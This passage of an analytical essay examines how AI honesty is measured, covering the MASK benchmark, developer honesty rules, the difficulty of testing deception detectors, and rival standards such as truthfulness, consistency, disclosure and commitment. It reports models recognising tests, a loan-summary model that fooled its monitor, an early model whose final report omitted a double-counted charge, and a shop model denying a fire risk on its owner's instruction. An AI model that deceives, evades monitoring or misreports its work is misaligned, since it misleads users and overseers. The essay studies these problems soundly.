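Differences of a few points between the best models mean little. When Ren and colleagues checked 150 results by hand, they agreed with the automatic scoring on only 86.4% of them. Models may also score high partly because they recognise the test. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* reports that Google's larger and newer models found most of the MASK prompts less realistic than prompts from real users. When researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of a MASK prompt's writer, its answer was often an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer.

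### What developers ask of their models

Ren and colleagues point out that in 2023 Anthropic described its honesty tests as checks on whether a model gave accurate and factual information. By that measure, a model becomes more honest just by learning more. The constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026 ties honesty to belief instead. Under it, Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true and should not create false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis.

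This rule covers only sincere assertions, which a speaker puts forward as her own view. If a user asks Claude to write a persuasive essay or play a role in a story, Claude may write things it doesn't believe, because both understand that these assertions are performative and don't express Claude's own view.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, also relies on what the model intends. Its 2025 versions tell the assistant that, by default, it should not mislead users by intentionally saying something untrue or deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding.

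The customer in the battery shop is asking a real question and doesn't know that the assistant has a script. The denial is therefore a sincere assertion, and it breaks both companies' rules if the model believes that the battery can burn. An owner may restrict what an assistant talks about, so the model could decline to discuss fires and instead refer her to the safety leaflet.

The distinction also affects how we read MASK scores. About a third of the private examples ask the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods or to write disinformation. The person who requests disinformation knows that it is false, so the model isn't deceiving her, although she may use the text to deceive others. There are good reasons to refuse, but they concern harm more than the model's honesty.

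### Why lie detectors are hard to test

A lie detector for AI might be a probe on a model's activations or a set of follow-up questions. To test it, researchers need examples they already know to be lies and others they know to be honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that we don't yet have good enough examples of strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something.

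A misleading act may be just a habit. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play gives its owner a false belief, but it may have learned only that whining opens the door. To find out, we could check whether it tries something else when the owner is obviously sceptical. The same question arises for a model that researchers trained to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities and penalising it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. This fooled the monitoring system, but the model may have been hiding its reasons or may just have picked up a biased way of writing.

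Another difficulty is that a model's beliefs may change with the context. If a model is keeping up a lie in one conversation, we have to ask it elsewhere what it believes, and then we need to know that it believes the same thing in both places. As in the battery shop, the prompt that puts the model under pressure may also have changed what it believes. Ren and colleagues left out prompts that claim to present new evidence, which helps, but a prompt can change a belief without mentioning evidence.

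We also know less about what models want than about what animals want. If an animal hides food, we can assume it wants to eat the food later and use that to work out what it believes. With a model, we often have to guess both the belief and the desire.

Researchers have tried several ways round these problems, none of them fully satisfactory:

- **Written reasoning.** If a model writes that it intends to deceive someone, the label is clear. But a detector tested only on such cases may fail on a model that doesn't write down its plans.
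- **Planted beliefs.** Researchers can train a model to accept a false fact, but they still have to check whether it believes the fact, which brings back the original problem.
- **Known falsehoods.** A detector could look for statements that the model believes to be false, whether or not it means to deceive anyone. This avoids questions about intention, but still requires knowing what the model believes.

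Looking inside the model may eventually help to separate inventions from honest mistakes. Anthropic used a tool that turns Claude Opus 5's activations into short English descriptions, and found that the descriptions often referred to fabrication when the model invented facts. But the analysis mostly covered an early version of the model and conversations that other monitors had already flagged, and it relied on another model's account of what the activations meant.

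In July 2026, EleutherAI, a research group, took part in a month-long contest in which 19 teams competed to build the best detector. A leaderboard can show which detector best matches the labels, but that detector may not catch a model with its own reasons to deceive if the labelled examples don't resemble that model.

We could also avoid mental states and measure only what models do, such as whether they say false things or behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. The paper on detectors mentions this as a possibly promising approach, though strictly speaking it would no longer detect deception.

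### Truthfulness

*Truthful AI* proposes judging AI systems mainly by whether what they say is true. Since no system can avoid every mistake, the paper suggests starting with "negligent falsehoods", statements that were unacceptably likely to be false and that the system could feasibly have recognised as such. This resembles negligence in law, where a court can ask what a careful driver would have seen without finding out what the actual driver was thinking.

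By this standard, the shop's model fails. Its statement was false, and the model could have avoided the mistake, since it answers correctly in a neutral conversation. The owner's instruction explains the falsehood but doesn't excuse it. We can judge this without knowing whether the instruction changed what the model believed.

A standard that counts only truth gives the wrong result if a shop opened last week and its model tells a customer, "No customer has ever reported a fire to us." The statement is true, so the model has done nothing wrong by this standard, but the customer will probably take it to mean that the battery is safe. The standard also counts a careless but sincere mistake against the model as much as a lie.

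Judgments of honesty also depend on what we count. Anthropic tests models on factual questions that they have to answer from memory, and scores them by subtracting wrong answers from right ones. Opus 5 scored higher than the older Opus 4.8. Its accuracy was 11% higher, but its rate of false answers was also 6% higher, partly because it was more willing to answer. This may suit a user who can check the answers, but someone who wants a model to avoid negligent falsehoods should object to guesses that it could have replaced with "I don't know".

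The truthfulness standard is compatible with every view of belief. Shanahan can apply it to a simple chatbot without saying that the chatbot believes anything. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who think models' outputs have no literal meaning, could apply it to the meaning users give those outputs. The harder problem is political, because someone has to decide which statements are true, and that gives them a good deal of power when the answer is disputed.

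### Consistency

An honest person's account of the facts changes when she learns something new and doesn't change when somebody offers her a commission. We can ask the same of a model by varying the evidence and the incentives separately. Suppose we ask about the battery many times under four conditions and record how often the model says that it can catch fire. The figures here are invented:

| | No new evidence | Laboratory report of fires |
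|---|---|---|
| No sales instruction | 90% | 99% |
| Sales instruction | 5% | 6% |

The evidence should make a difference, and the instruction shouldn't. In this example the instruction makes nearly all the difference, so the model fails.

One defense of the shop's model is that the instruction is evidence, because the owner may know more about the battery than the model does. We could test this by telling the model that a rival shop sells the same battery under another name. If the model denies the fire risk for its own shop's battery but warns customers about the rival's, it isn't just deferring to the owner's knowledge of the product.

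If we stop calling the neutral answer a belief, MASK becomes a test of this kind. Its results then show how often pressure changes a model's answer, and its main finding is that larger models were no better at resisting pressure. A skeptic about belief can accept all of this as long as she doesn't call the changed answers lies.

The consistency standard can't catch a model that lies consistently. A model trained to deny the fire risk everywhere would pass, unless we counted its failure to respond to the report. The standard can also be too harsh, because it fails a model that changes its answers to cover something up, but also one that is easily swayed or was asked for a story. We also have to apply the standard to claims rather than advice. A model can reasonably recommend more caution to a customer with a small child while giving both customers the same account of the risk.

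Interpretationists and dispositionalists should like this standard, since they look for belief in how a system behaves across situations. Representationalists can treat meeting it as indirect evidence of belief. But the standard works badly if the model can distinguish tests from other conversations.

### Disclosure

A tester can also compare a model's statements with the information it was given. If its instructions contain a recall notice and it tells a customer that there has been no recall, we can judge its honesty without asking what it believes. More than a quarter of MASK's private examples supply the facts in the system prompt, so the researchers skip the neutral questions and check the reply against the prompt.

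A stricter standard also requires the model to volunteer relevant information. Anthropic gives its models a dataset with a planted flaw, such as missing values, and checks whether they mention the flaw in their analysis. Opus 5 mentioned it every time. In another case, however, an early version of the model was auditing expenses and noticed that one receipt would be counted twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and note the overlap, but its final report gave the total with both charges and no note. A reader can find the omission by comparing the reasoning with the report, without needing a theory of belief.

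In the battery shop, whether the model passes depends on the system prompt. If the prompt includes the manufacturer's safety sheet, which warns of fires, the model fails because its denial contradicts the sheet. In the original example, the prompt says only that the model must tell customers the battery cannot catch fire. The model learned about battery fires in training, but nothing in the text contradicts its denial, so it passes. The owner can therefore make the model pass by leaving the safety sheet out of the prompt. This is a serious gap in the test, because models learn most of what they can tell us in training.

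The standard can also penalise a good answer. Suppose the sheet mistakenly says that the battery weighs 40 kilograms, and the model tells the customer that it weighs 400 grams. The answer is true and helpful, but it contradicts what the model was told. A model that overlooks a warning on page 80 of its instructions is careless rather than dishonest, but the standard treats it the same as a model that read the warning and hid it.

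Ren and colleagues count only false statements. In a forum post announcing their test, also called *The MASK Benchmark*, they say that a lie of omission is counted as evasion, although it can still manipulate what the user believes. Developers who want to measure omissions have to decide what a model should volunteer. For example, a bank's assistant should warn a customer about a fee but shouldn't tell her another customer's balance.

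The disclosure standard is compatible with all four views of belief, because it only involves comparing texts. A representationalist would add that a model may have information in its context without representing it.

### Commitment

The philosopher Robert Brandom explains assertion in terms of responsibility. On his account, someone who makes a claim allows others to rely on it and draw conclusions from it. She also commits herself to giving reasons if challenged, and to withdrawing the claim if she can't defend it. This definition doesn't depend on what she privately believes.

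In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton applies this approach to language models. When a user says that Australia's capital is Canberra, not Sydney, a model will apologise and correct itself, so it responds to the norms of conversation. But if the user starts a new conversation, it may make the same mistake. Leighton thinks a model can't recognise a claim as its own or answer for it later. Its output can work as a commitment in a conversation, but responsibility falls on the people who develop, deploy and use the model.

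Leighton considers whether a model with a lasting memory would be different, and replies that storing earlier statements isn't the same as treating them as binding. Suppose an agent gives a customer the wrong delivery date, finds the mistake a week later, and writes to correct it without being asked. It would be doing much of what we expect of a responsible speaker, though Leighton would still say it lacked the necessary self-awareness. He also treats it as agreed that models have no beliefs. Interpretationists would dispute this, but the standard doesn't depend on it.

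On the commitment account, the shop has vouched for the battery. The customer is entitled to conclude that she can charge it overnight beside her bed, and if she asks why it is safe, the shop owes her a reason. If it has none, it should withdraw the claim. This holds whether the owner is lying or has never thought about the battery's safety, and whether or not the model understands what it wrote.

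The account is less good at identifying dishonesty. A salesman might be privately convinced that the battery is dangerous but have a clean laboratory certificate for it. He can defend everything he says and offers a refund if he turns out to be wrong, so he meets all his commitments, but he is still lying. A shop that relied in good faith on a forged certificate would have to withdraw its claim, even though it had been honest. The account also has trouble with true statements that mislead, because the shop can defend the words it used without defending what the customer took them to mean.

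This standard fits the skeptical view well, since somebody can be responsible under it even if the model asserts nothing. It is also compatible with the other views, because a model could have beliefs and still be unable to pay for the damage after a fire.

### What is lost without belief

Suppose two shop assistants, Anna and Boris, tell customers that a battery can't catch fire. Anna believes this because she read it in a faulty manual. Boris knows from his last job that it can, but he wants his commission. Both make a false claim that they could have checked. Neither contradicts any document in the shop, and the shop owes both sets of customers the same explanation. The truthfulness, disclosure and commitment standards therefore treat the two alike, though most of us would say that only Boris is dishonest.

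The difference affects what they do next. If we show them a report of battery fires, Anna will probably stop telling customers that the battery is safe, while Boris, who already knew about the danger, will look for another excuse. If we take away his commission, he may start telling the truth. A developer whose model says false things faces the same choice between giving it better information and changing what its training rewards.

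A tester using the consistency standard can distinguish Anna from Boris because she varies the evidence and incentives. But the more situations she tries, the closer her conclusions come to a claim about belief. If an assistant orders a fire extinguisher, warns the insurer, and denies the risk only to people who might buy the battery, most of us will say we have found out what he believes. A skeptic can use a similar pattern in a model's behavior to predict what it will do without calling the pattern belief.

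The idea of betrayal remains the hardest to replace. A customer whose kitchen has burned down may need to know only that the shop's statement was false, that the shop could have avoided it, and who will pay. A developer who relies on a model to report its own mistakes also needs to know whether it would conceal one if it had a reason to. Past accuracy doesn't settle that, because a model that is hiding something may give true answers until it has a reason to give a false one.
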